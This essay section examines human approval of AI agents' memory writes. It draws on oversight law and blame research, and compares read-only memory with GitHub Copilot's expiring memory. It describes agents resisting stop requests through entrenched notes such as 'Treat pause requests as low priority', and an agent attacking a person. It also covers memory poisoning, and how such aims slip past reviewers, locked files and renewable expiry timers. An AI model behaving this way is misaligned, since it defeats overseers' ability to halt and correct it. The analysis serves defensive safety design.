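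### The assumption behind 41 oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, mostly laws and bills. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, or give rights to the people affected. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input but do not define the word precisely. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result. A rule requiring a person to approve each memory write has the same form.

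His first objection is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Adding any person to the process is enough to escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions. Giving that person real discretion helps less than one might hope. London police officers who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain someone the tool would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

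The usual remedies have also fallen short. In some studies, explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm's recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong, and greater transparency made people worse at spotting a model's errors. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green cites one contrary evaluation, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's mistakes. One good result is compatible with his claim that oversight is unreliable.

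Agencies adopt predictive software because it forecasts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the forecasts, which Green considers harder than making a forecast oneself. The same problem applies to a paid checker reading an agent's notes about an unfamiliar codebase, but not to the engineer in the migration case, who gave the original instruction.

The second objection, which would hold even if reviewers improved, is that requiring human oversight makes officials and the public comfortable with software they might otherwise reject, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the software to the people who operate it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the errors and biases of COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It still let judges use the score in sentencing, provided that they exercised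 discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which is the influence that troubled the court in the first place.

Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him wrongly. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated better but puts more of the responsibility on the leaders who bought the system and the companies that sold it. A developer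 could use the same defence for agent memory by advertising an agent that learns from experience, then blaming the person who clicked "accept" when it learns something harmful.

Green would put the burden of proof on agencies, which would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision. The justification would first address whether the use is acceptable at all, because Green considers some uses, such as police facial recognition, wrong however accurate they become. It would then weigh how much individual discretion the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm proved in tests. An agency that wanted people to oversee the algorithm would have to show by experiment that they can, first with lay volunteers and then with the officials who would do the job. It would also have to keep monitoring those officials after launch. The public or an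 elected body would accept or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology.

A company that followed this advice would explain why its agent needs to write its own memory, then measure and publish its reviewers' catch rate, before telling anyone that human approval made the agent safe. The public vote has no obvious equivalent for private software. A large customer or an outside auditor could demand the evidence, but neither represents the strangers an agent may contact, such as Shambaugh, whom the MJ Rathbun agent contacted.

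### Moral crumple zones and the Tempe crash

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this kind of blame after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the person nearest the controls may take the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". According to the summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

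A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the courts can treat a human overseer when oversight fails. On 18 March 2018 a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). LAist reports that the offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could later reclassify as a misdemeanour. Prosecutors had announced in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

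In a newspaper column reposted on his blog Memex, John Naughton places Vasquez in Elish's moral crumple zone alongside the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Air France pilots. The comparison is partly fair, because Uber designed the system, chose to test it on the road and gave one person the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself, a job in which attention tends to drift.

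But Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because an attentive driver might have braked in time. Motor Authority, citing a local television station, reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause. The board found in 2019 that her phone had distracted her. It also listed contributing failures by Uber, including poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and not doing enough about the complacency that automation encourages. Vasquez still acted as a crumple zone for the rest of the blame, because the investigators found fault with both her and the company but only she was convicted.

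A memory reviewer usually has less control than Vasquez had. She was in the car and could brake when the danger appeared. The person who approved the migration note has no way to stop the agent when it retrieves the note for the billing system two weeks later, and may not know that the agent is running. The reviewer does have more time to decide than a driver, if the employer allows it.

### How observers share out blame

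In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) gave people hypothetical cases in which two drivers, each either human or machine, shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

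When an agent saves a bad note by itself, it makes the only visible error. Under mandatory approval, a person has also erred by accepting the note, and observers may blame the agent less than they would have without the approval. The researchers worried that juries would respond too weakly to defective cars for this reason. People could blame a memory reviewer less because the reviewer acts well before the harm instead of during it, but nobody seems to have tested that.

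Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) studied a situation closer to sign-off in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, people were less likely to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect the doctor.

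If observers judge memory reviewers in the same way, a reviewer who wants to avoid blame has reason to accept any entry that looks ordinary. Some of the most harmful entries in the experiments described earlier looked ordinary. The analogy is loose, since medicine has recognised standards of care and memory review has none. Both studies also asked laypeople to judge short written scenarios, whereas a court hears evidence about how much control the person had.

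If reviewers react like the participants in the drone-crash experiment, those without a meaningful choice may click "accept" without feeling they have decided anything, and later learn that other people believe they made a decision.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European data protection law has the longest history of attempts to distinguish real human review from a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can take such a decision if a contract requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. *Explaining automated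 decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links the rule to an €825 million fine for Uber.

Because of the word "solely", a company may try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything, as Green describes. Regulators have tried to prevent this through guidance. The working party of EU data protection authorities said in 2018 that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator said in 2020 that rubber-stamping does not take a decision outside Article 22. Both also expected the reviewer to have the competence and authority to change the result.

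The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related attempt to avoid responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low SCHUFA score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

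Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if there is a decision, if automated processing alone produced it, and if it significantly affects someone. In a case about SCHUFA's credit scores, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself the decision where the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. Otherwise SCHUFA could avoid the rule by calling its score preparation, and the duty to explain would fall on the bank, which generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains.

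A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's description of how much weight lenders give the score. The judgment did not decide how carefully a bank employee would have to review an application for the review to count. The court's attention to what settles the outcome in practice, even when someone else acts last, is also relevant to agent memory. If a reviewer accepts whatever the agent proposes, the proposal plays the determining role.

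Dependence on an automated output is harder to prove for memory than for loans. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, its records show that it depends on the score. A high approval rate for memory entries, as the earlier calculation showed, does not reveal whether the reviewer was paying attention. Some of the guidance that Green reviewed warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. He objects that people who override an algorithm usually make the result worse, so a quota of disagreements would not make the oversight effective. A quota would also push careful memory reviewers to refuse harmless notes to look independent.

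### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, put the distinction into UK statute by replacing the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (the automated evaluation of personal characteristics). The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, declaring that human involvement in particular cases is or isn't meaningful. Such regulations could either accept or exclude a quick click of approval.

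The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. There, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Every approval screen provides that opportunity as soon as someone installs it, so the decision doesn't count as entirely automated even if the reviewer reads nothing. Under the general test, someone would have to find out what the reviewer did.

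The Act also relaxed the rules by letting organisations leave significant decisions entirely to software if they inform the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This does not apply to cases that involve sensitive data or rely on one particular legal basis for processing. A briefing on the bill, published by the UK Parliament, objected that a human in the loop, "although not a panacea", was working as a safety net. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for public bodies, calls for timely, meaningful and competent human review.

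The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been drafting guidance on the new test. Its *What is ADM?* (2026) tells organisations to ask whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether a human was meaningfully involved. The ICO warns that an organisation that misidentifies the decision can easily look for human involvement at the wrong point.

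Suppose a recruitment agent proposes the note "Candidates from this agency tend to withdraw", and a manager approves it in March. In June the agent uses the note to drop an applicant whom no human has considered. The draft doesn't discuss memory, but on its reasoning the employer would struggle to count the March approval as human involvement in the June decision.

Employers have already made simpler mistakes about human oversight. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its finding that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many had described their tools as decision support, although in practice there was often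 no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Organisations do not yet have a settled answer. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to finish its guidance in summer 2026 and that a statutory code would follow in 2027. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called the guidance "forthcoming".

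The regulator opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026, which Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) describes. The regulator lists human approval for high-risk actions among emerging safeguards and expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to what an agent can do with personal data. It also suggests registering every agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. The owner would be answerable for the whole arrangement, including how many entries a reviewer has to read, whereas an approval log identifies only the reviewer.

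### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (2024) goes furthest in describing what an overseer needs. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

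These requirements overlap heavily with the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues demand. They place the duty on the companies that build and use the system. A company could not meet them by proving that someone clicked "accept".

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that migrates databases or fixes open-source code probably falls outside both groups, whatever it saves in its memory.

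*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) criticises UK and EU law for focusing on certain human-machine arrangements that may not achieve what legislators want. It argues that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law should assign responsibility without "scapegoating". Article 14 partly addresses this through design, but it doesn't settle who is liable when a well-equipped overseer misses something.

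### The case for a named person with a defined job

Recording a reviewer's name in a log may make the reviewer work harder, though critics of human oversight can make it sound like only a way to assign blame. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people work with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those they held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much.

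*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience, they don't know what that audience believes, and the audience cares more about how they reached the decision than how it turned out. A log that nobody opens until something breaks meets few of these conditions, because by then people know the outcome and which answer the audience would have preferred. A weekly conversation in which a colleague picks five approvals and asks for the reasons would come much closer.

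Some legal scholars doubt that the law should require a human at all. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) finds it puzzling that lawmakers want a human in the loop given significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. Her argument is strongest where someone has measured how well the automated alternative works, as Anthropic did for shell commands. Nobody has done this for memory entries.

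Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, defend human involvement but criticise how lawmakers usually go about it. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In this trap, a policymaker notices that an algorithm is bad at something, adds a person to compensate, and assumes the combination will have the strengths of both. It may instead have the weaknesses of both, because people behave differently when a machine does part of their job.

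Crootof and colleagues propose instead to regulate the human and the machine as one system, starting with a decision about what the person is there to do. The many roles they describe include correcting errors, slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the people affected and providing someone to hold accountable. Each role has different requirements. A memory reviewer who is supposed to correct errors needs context, time and the power to refuse. One who only slows the agent down needs none of these and could be replaced by a timer. One who is there to be accountable needs enough control for the accountability to be fair.

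Green, like Crootof and colleagues, rejects adding a human carelessly and would look at the whole system before judging the person in it. But he would presume that oversight fails until an institution shows otherwise, while Crootof and colleagues look for ways to make particular roles work. They draw on human factors engineering, the study of how to fit jobs and machines to the people who use them. For memory approval, Green's presumption seems safer until someone has measured how often reviewers catch bad entries, and Crootof and colleagues offer better advice on how to raise that rate.

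*Humans Outside the Loop* instead proposes moving liability from the people inside the loop to the organisations outside it that make the choices behind an AI product. It notes that contracts limiting liability distance these organisations from the harm they cause. A reviewer's signature could distance them further.

### Four hundred entries and no power to stop the agent

A hypothetical contractor, Dana, approves memory writes for a fleet of migration agents. She gets 400 entries in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. She can accept or refuse an entry, but she can't see the conversation behind it, ask the engineer what they meant, or pause an agent that is already acting on something she doubts. One afternoon she accepts "Treat pause requests as low priority". Three weeks later an agent ignores a request to stop and takes down a customer's billing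 system, and the log shows that Dana approved the entry.

Dana would eventually approve a harmful entry even if she were very good at her job. If one entry in a hundred is harmful, she sees four harmful entries a shift and 20 in a five-day week. If she catches 90 per cent of them and the reviews are independent, the earlier formula for repeated proposals gives about an 88 per cent chance that she accepts at least one in a week. Few people could catch that many at Dana's pace, so the real figure would be higher. An employer who punished every harmful approval would end up punishing nearly everyone who did the job for long, whether or not they had been careless.

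Green would ask whether the company had tested people's ability to judge these entries in 72 seconds without context. If it hadn't, it had no grounds for counting Dana's approval as a safeguard, and the managers who set the pace are more responsible for the outage than she is. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, she probably isn't morally responsible at all, because she lacked the knowledge to judge the entry and had little power over what the agent did with it. That defence would be weaker if she had been watching a film and accepted the entry without looking at it.

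The law would probably give Dana little help. Article 14 would require that an overseer be able to halt a high-risk system, and Article 26 would require the company to give her authority and support, but a database migration is probably not a high-risk use. The UK test is whether her involvement was meaningful, but it covers only significant decisions about a person, and the migration may not involve one. Dana's contract and her employer's disciplinary policy would matter more.

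Someone persuaded by Crootof and colleagues would redesign the job before arguing about blame. If Dana's role is to correct errors, the company could give her 40 entries a shift, or 12 minutes each, along with the conversation that produced each entry and a button that pauses the agent. It could also tell her when an entry she accepted later caused trouble. The company would need ten reviewers to cover the same 400 entries. Each would see two harmful entries a week and, at a 90 per cent catch rate, would have a 19 per cent chance of accepting at least one. The company's weekly chance of accepting at least one would stay at 88 per cent unless the extra time improved the reviewers' catch rate.

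Making Dana personally accountable but giving her no more time for each entry could change her behaviour without improving her judgement. The easiest way to protect herself would be to refuse anything she doesn't immediately understand. That would keep out some dangerous notes but also many useful ones, and her manager would soon ask why the agents kept forgetting things. If the company wants her to read more carefully, it has to give her fewer entries or more help. If it won't, its log should at least include the manager who set her quota and the executive who decided that the agents could write to memory.

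## Read-only memory that only people may write

Dana would have nothing to approve if her company's agents couldn't write to memory at all. People would write the standing instructions, the agents would read them, and the software would refuse any attempt by an agent to change them. The store in the memory loop then changes only when a person edits it:

$$M_{t+1} = \begin{cases} E(M_t) & \text{if a person makes the edit } E \\ M_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

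The agent can no longer write to the store. "Always finish the migration, even if told to wait" could enter it only if a person wrote it, and an engineer who had given an order for one night probably wouldn't bother.

### How the software refuses a write

To make a file read-only for an agent, software that the agent doesn't control has to block its writes. An instruction to leave the file alone isn't enough, because the agent may ignore it or lose track of it. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes such a block in Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents. A memory store appears to the agent as a folder of files, and if the developer attached it as read-only, the filesystem rejects every write the agent attempts. People can still edit the files through a web console or their own programs, and the service keeps a history of changes.

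Letta and LangChain, which make software for building agents, offer similar controls. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* gives the example of a block of company policies that the agent can see but not update. LangChain recommends read-only memory for shared policies because a malicious user could otherwise plant instructions that affect other users. It suggests human approval for shared memory that the agent can write to. In all three products, the agent can write to ordinary memory unless the developer chooses otherwise, although LangChain's managed service has an instructions file that the agent can never change.

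Claude Code separates its two kinds of memory by author. Anthropic describes the file CLAUDE.md as "instructions you write" and auto memory as "notes Claude writes itself", and the agent loads both at the start of every session. AGENTS.md is a similar instruction file that many coding agents can read. However, CLAUDE.md is an ordinary file, and a user can ask the agent to add to it. Making it read-only requires a permission rule that denies edits. Claude Code enforces such rules whatever the model decides, even in the mode that skips permission prompts. The rule would need to cover both shell commands and the agent's editing tool, since either can change a file.

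### Human-written and model-written instruction files

Read-only memory would have little downside if people wrote much better instructions than agents do. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, using 138 coding tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had added an instruction file. Four agents attempted each task once with no file, once with a file a model had generated from the repository, and once with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

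| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average success | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average cost per task | $0.46 | $0.56 | $0.55 |

The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about 4 percentage points. That difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.038), but wouldn't be after a strict correction for the four comparisons made. Neither kind of file was clearly better or worse than no file, and both raised costs by about a fifth. On 300 further tasks from SWE-bench Lite, where no developers' files existed, model-written files left average success almost unchanged (48.3 per cent against 48.8) and raised costs by 20 per cent.

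Another test suggests why the developers' files did better. When the researchers deleted all other documentation from the repositories, the model-written files improved results by 2.7 per cent on average and outperformed the developers' files. A model's summary of a repository mostly repeats what the next agent could have read there. Developers can add information that the repository doesn't contain, as the engineer in the migration case could have added that the order was for one night.

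The comparison is limited evidence about memory. The model-written files came from a single look at each repository, whereas an agent's notes build up over weeks of work. Passing tests also shows little about safety. People may not have written all of the developers' files, either. An AI-text detector rated them much less likely to be machine-made than the generated ones, but Gloaguen and colleagues conclude only that people probably wrote or edited them.

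Khatri (2026) repeated part of the test in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, using newer models and real AGENTS.md files from three repositories. Claude Code passed 53.3 per cent of its runs without the file and 55.6 per cent with it always in context. Codex passed 58.8 per cent without it and 56.9 per cent with it. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it would often have missed even a 30-point difference. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had made design or wiring mistakes that no fact about the repository would have prevented.

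So human authorship seems to improve performance modestly at best, and the case for read-only memory has to rest mainly on control.

### Cursor's move from memories to rules

When Cursor removed its memories feature and the approval prompts that came with it, it advised users to export their old memories into Rules. The user in *Are my memories gone?* had called the memories a "competitive advantage", but after exporting them decided that they were "almost no different" from rule files and that removing the feature made sense.

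The text may well have been the same, but notes that the software had managed were now instructions for people to maintain. In *Agents have lost access to memory capability*, another user reports moving only "the ones that I still wanted", which required a decision about each memory. The forum's advice didn't mention checking the notes first, and someone who pasted in the whole export could have turned every old note into an instruction without reading any of them.

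Moving the text to Rules doesn't necessarily make it read-only either. Cursor keeps project rules as files inside the project, so an agent that edits code may be able to edit them too unless something blocks it.

### Authored or merely approved

Claude Code has the same ambiguity. Its set-up command has the agent draft CLAUDE.md from the codebase, and an audit command has the agent propose edits to existing instructions and apply them if the user approves. A user who accepts the draft and the edits could end up with a file of "instructions you write" that contains none of their own sentences.

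Anthropic also suggests that when a memory store has outgrown its purpose, the developer can attach it as read-only and give the agent a new one to write to. The old store may consist entirely of the agent's own notes. If those notes include an entrenched aim, the agent can no longer strengthen it but will keep reading it.

A person should be able to explain, without looking at the agent's draft, why a memory entry is needed and when it stops applying. This is a better test of authorship than whether they typed the entry, because someone can retype a draft without thinking about it. An engineer who already knows which software tests are slow can paste in the agent's list and still count as its author, but a manager who pastes in "Treat pause requests as low priority" because it sounds efficient has only approved the agent's entry.

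Authoring also limits how much gets in. Suppose an agent proposes *N* entries, a share *p* of them is harmful, and reviewers have a catch rate of *c*. If people instead write *W* entries, of which a share *q* is harmful, read-only memory lets in fewer harmful entries when

$$Wq < Np(1-c)$$

If Dana reviews 400 entries a shift, one in a hundred is harmful, and she catches 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did, she lets in about 3.5 harmful entries a shift. A team that wrote ten rules in that time would do as badly only if it got more than a third of them wrong. This count doesn't measure how much harm each entry does, and a rule that people write for every agent may affect more agents than a note does. The advantage disappears if the team pastes in whatever the agent drafts, because *W* then climbs towards *N*.

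To keep rule-writing with people, the agent could report what happened without suggesting a rule. For example, it could write, "The full test suite took 22 minutes, and I ran it four times," and an engineer would decide what future agents should do. Later sessions wouldn't read the report. Nobody appears to have tested whether people write better rules this way.

### Effect on an entrenched goal

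Read-only access blocks all of the agent's own writes to the store it covers. The catch rate for those writes is 1, so an aim can't spread through them however large *R₀* is, and an agent that tries to save the same note every week fails every time. The agent also couldn't merge two migration notes into a broader one, as happened in the spring clean-up. It could still persuade a person to add the note, but adding it would take that person some work.

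Read-only access does not protect against a bad instruction from a person. If MJ Rathbun's operator typed "Don't stand down" into SOUL.md, locking the file against the agent would have changed nothing. With a catch rate of 1, the earlier rough calculation gives about a 19 per cent chance of preventing the attack on Shambaugh, barely more than the 17 per cent for a very good reviewer.

Agents generally do what these files tell them, so a bad instruction is likely to affect their work, just as a good one is. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't.

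Rules also go out of date. A rule such as "Wait for Priya's approval before a migration" causes trouble once Priya has left, and an agent that discovers this can't correct the file. Anthropic advises people to review their instruction files periodically for outdated or conflicting rules, and read-only memory makes that review more important.

The biggest gap is that an agent can usually write somewhere else that it will read later. In Claude Code, auto memory is on by default in local sessions, so a team that locks CLAUDE.md may still leave auto memory writable. Claude Code also loads a subfolder's CLAUDE.md when the agent works on files there, and an agent that can create files could create one. A locked CLAUDE.md can also import another file, and anyone who can edit that file can change the instructions. Protecting a store therefore requires protecting every file it imports. Even then,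 an aim could persist in places nobody regards as memory, such as code comments.

Developers often leave a writable store in place deliberately. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for a whole organisation beside writable ones for each user. This keeps one user's odd note away from everyone else, but the note can still affect that user's own sessions. It might also conflict with the official rules. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instruction files, and it could presumably do the same with a locked rule and a saved note. Locking a rule such as "Stop when a colleague asks" therefore keeps it in the file but doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it.

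### What the agent can't record

In one of Khatri's repositories, a useful entry in AGENTS.md warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file always in context, and it finished about ten minutes sooner with the file. The comparison covers only five tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern after the fact, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

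An agent with writable memory might have recorded the warning after one slow run. With read-only memory, every session has the same problem until a person notices it and writes the warning down. Anthropic recommends adding to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, so even users who follow that advice will see some mistakes twice. In a large team, the person who sees the second mistake may not recognize it as a repeat because they never saw the first.

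Some experiments suggest that agents lose little when they cannot write their own instructions. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested skills, which are packages of guidance and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of task. When one session wrote the skills and a fresh agent used them, results were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Curated skills raised results by 18.2 to 24.8 points. On investment tasks, *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that skills the agents wrote for themselves used up context and turns and rarely improved accuracy.

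The agents in those tests hadn't built up their skills through repeated work, though building up skills that way is the main reason to give an agent memory. In a follow-up experiment, *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) found a small benefit from self-written skills. It suggests, but did not test, that skills might help more if they persisted and someone tested and corrected them over time.

The SE-Agent experiment described earlier comes closer. The agent's saved strategies helped it solve more coding problems, and it would have lost that gain if it could not save them. But it also refused far fewer requests for malicious code when it had its saved strategies and memories.

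## Expiring memory and GitHub Copilot's 28-day rule

Read-only memory prevents an agent from saving bad lessons, but also useful ones. Expiring memory lets the agent save both, and the software deletes each entry after a set time unless something renews it. The note "Always finish the migration, even if told to wait" might then be deleted within a month, even if no engineer ever noticed it. GitHub applies a rule of this kind to Copilot Memory, and Copilot also checks each entry before relying on it.

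### How Copilot checks and deletes a memory

When Copilot saves a fact about a repository, it cites the code that supports the fact. GitHub gives the example of a note that a version number must match in the client software, the server and the documentation, with a citation to one line in each of the three files. Before using the note in a later session, Copilot looks up those lines in the version of the code it is working on. Copilot can also pick up facts from proposed changes that nobody accepted, and this check should stop it from acting on code that never became part of the project.

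Copilot deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days. GitHub says the timer "may reset" when Copilot successfully validates and uses an entry, and VS Code's documentation describes the same rule. Neither explains when a use would not reset it. The feature is still in public preview, so GitHub may change it.

The limit originally sounded stricter. In January 2026 GitHub announced that memories expired automatically after 28 days, and GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) repeated this in March without mentioning renewal. But according to its engineering post on the feature, GitHub encouraged agents to store a useful memory again to refresh its timestamp, so entries could probably outlast the limit from the start.

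The documented rule covers only memories in GitHub's cloud service. VS Code has an experimental option that keeps repository facts in a file beside the code, and its documentation gives no expiry date for them. Switching memory off for a repository stops Copilot from reading the existing facts but doesn't delete them (GitHub). Presumably they expire if memory stays off.

### GitHub's test with planted memories

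GitHub tested the check by planting false memories in repositories. Each memory contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent places. GitHub reports that "across all test cases" the agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories.

GitHub was testing its own system and did not publish the number of cases, which makes a large difference. If agents handle all *n* independent cases correctly, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

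$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This comes to about 26 per cent for 10 cases and 3 per cent for 100. GitHub still told customers in March that "stale or inaccurate context is never used".

The planted memories were also the kind that a citation check is best at catching. A subtler attacker would cite a real line of the deployment script, describe it correctly, and add an instruction to skip the security check. GitHub does not report testing such a memory. It also did not test preferences, because Copilot stored only repository facts until May 2026.

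GitHub's software prompts the agent to verify a memory but does not enforce the check the way a read-only setting blocks changes to a file. The result suggests that agents usually followed the prompt when a memory was obviously wrong, but an agent that already favours a memory may check it less strictly.

### A fixed deadline and a renewable one

A fixed 28-day limit removes every entry by day 28, however useful it has been. If each use restarts the timer instead, an entry the agent uses every week can last indefinitely, because the timer never gets past day 7.

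Real use is less regular. Suppose that uses come at random, with an average gap of *g* days, and that each one resets a timer of *T* days. The entry survives until the first gap longer than *T*, so its average life is

$$L = g\,(e^{T/g} - 1)$$

With *T* set to 28, the two rules compare as follows:

| Average gap between uses | Average uses, fixed limit | Average uses, renewal | Average life, renewal |
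|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.3 | 0.4 | 33 days |
| 30 days | 0.9 | 1.5 | 46 days |
| 14 days | 2 | 6.4 | 89 days |
| 7 days | 4 | 54 | 375 days |
| 3.5 days | 8 | 2,980 | 29 years |

The rules hardly differ for entries the agent rarely needs, but the renewable deadline has almost no effect on an entry it uses twice a week. Renewal therefore removes the notes that matter little and keeps the ones that shape the agent's behaviour most, including any entrenched aim. GitHub says only that use "may" reset the timer, which could weaken this effect. If only half the uses of a weekly-used entry reset the timer, its average life falls from 375 days to 89.

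Preferences have more chances than repository facts to be used within any 28 days. A repository fact applies in one codebase, but GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026) explains that a preference can follow its user across all their repositories. In GitHub's original design, each session also began with the most recent memories, so refreshing an entry's timestamp made the agent more likely to see it again.

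Renewal is a common idea in memory research. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes forgetting by age from forgetting by lack of use. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a decay curve that restarts after each successful retrieval. An agent with that design could preserve a note just by retrieving it. A file that the agent reads in every session, as MJ Rathbun read SOUL.md, would never fade.

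An aim can also outlast a fixed deadline, because the deadline applies to each entry separately and the aim can carry over from one entry to another. In the migration case, the agent saved its first note on Monday and used it two weeks later, when it also saved the second. A fixed 28-day rule would delete the first note on day 28 and the second on day 42, so a clean-up later in the spring would have nothing to merge. But if the clean-up ran on day 20, the merged note would get a new 28-day deadline.

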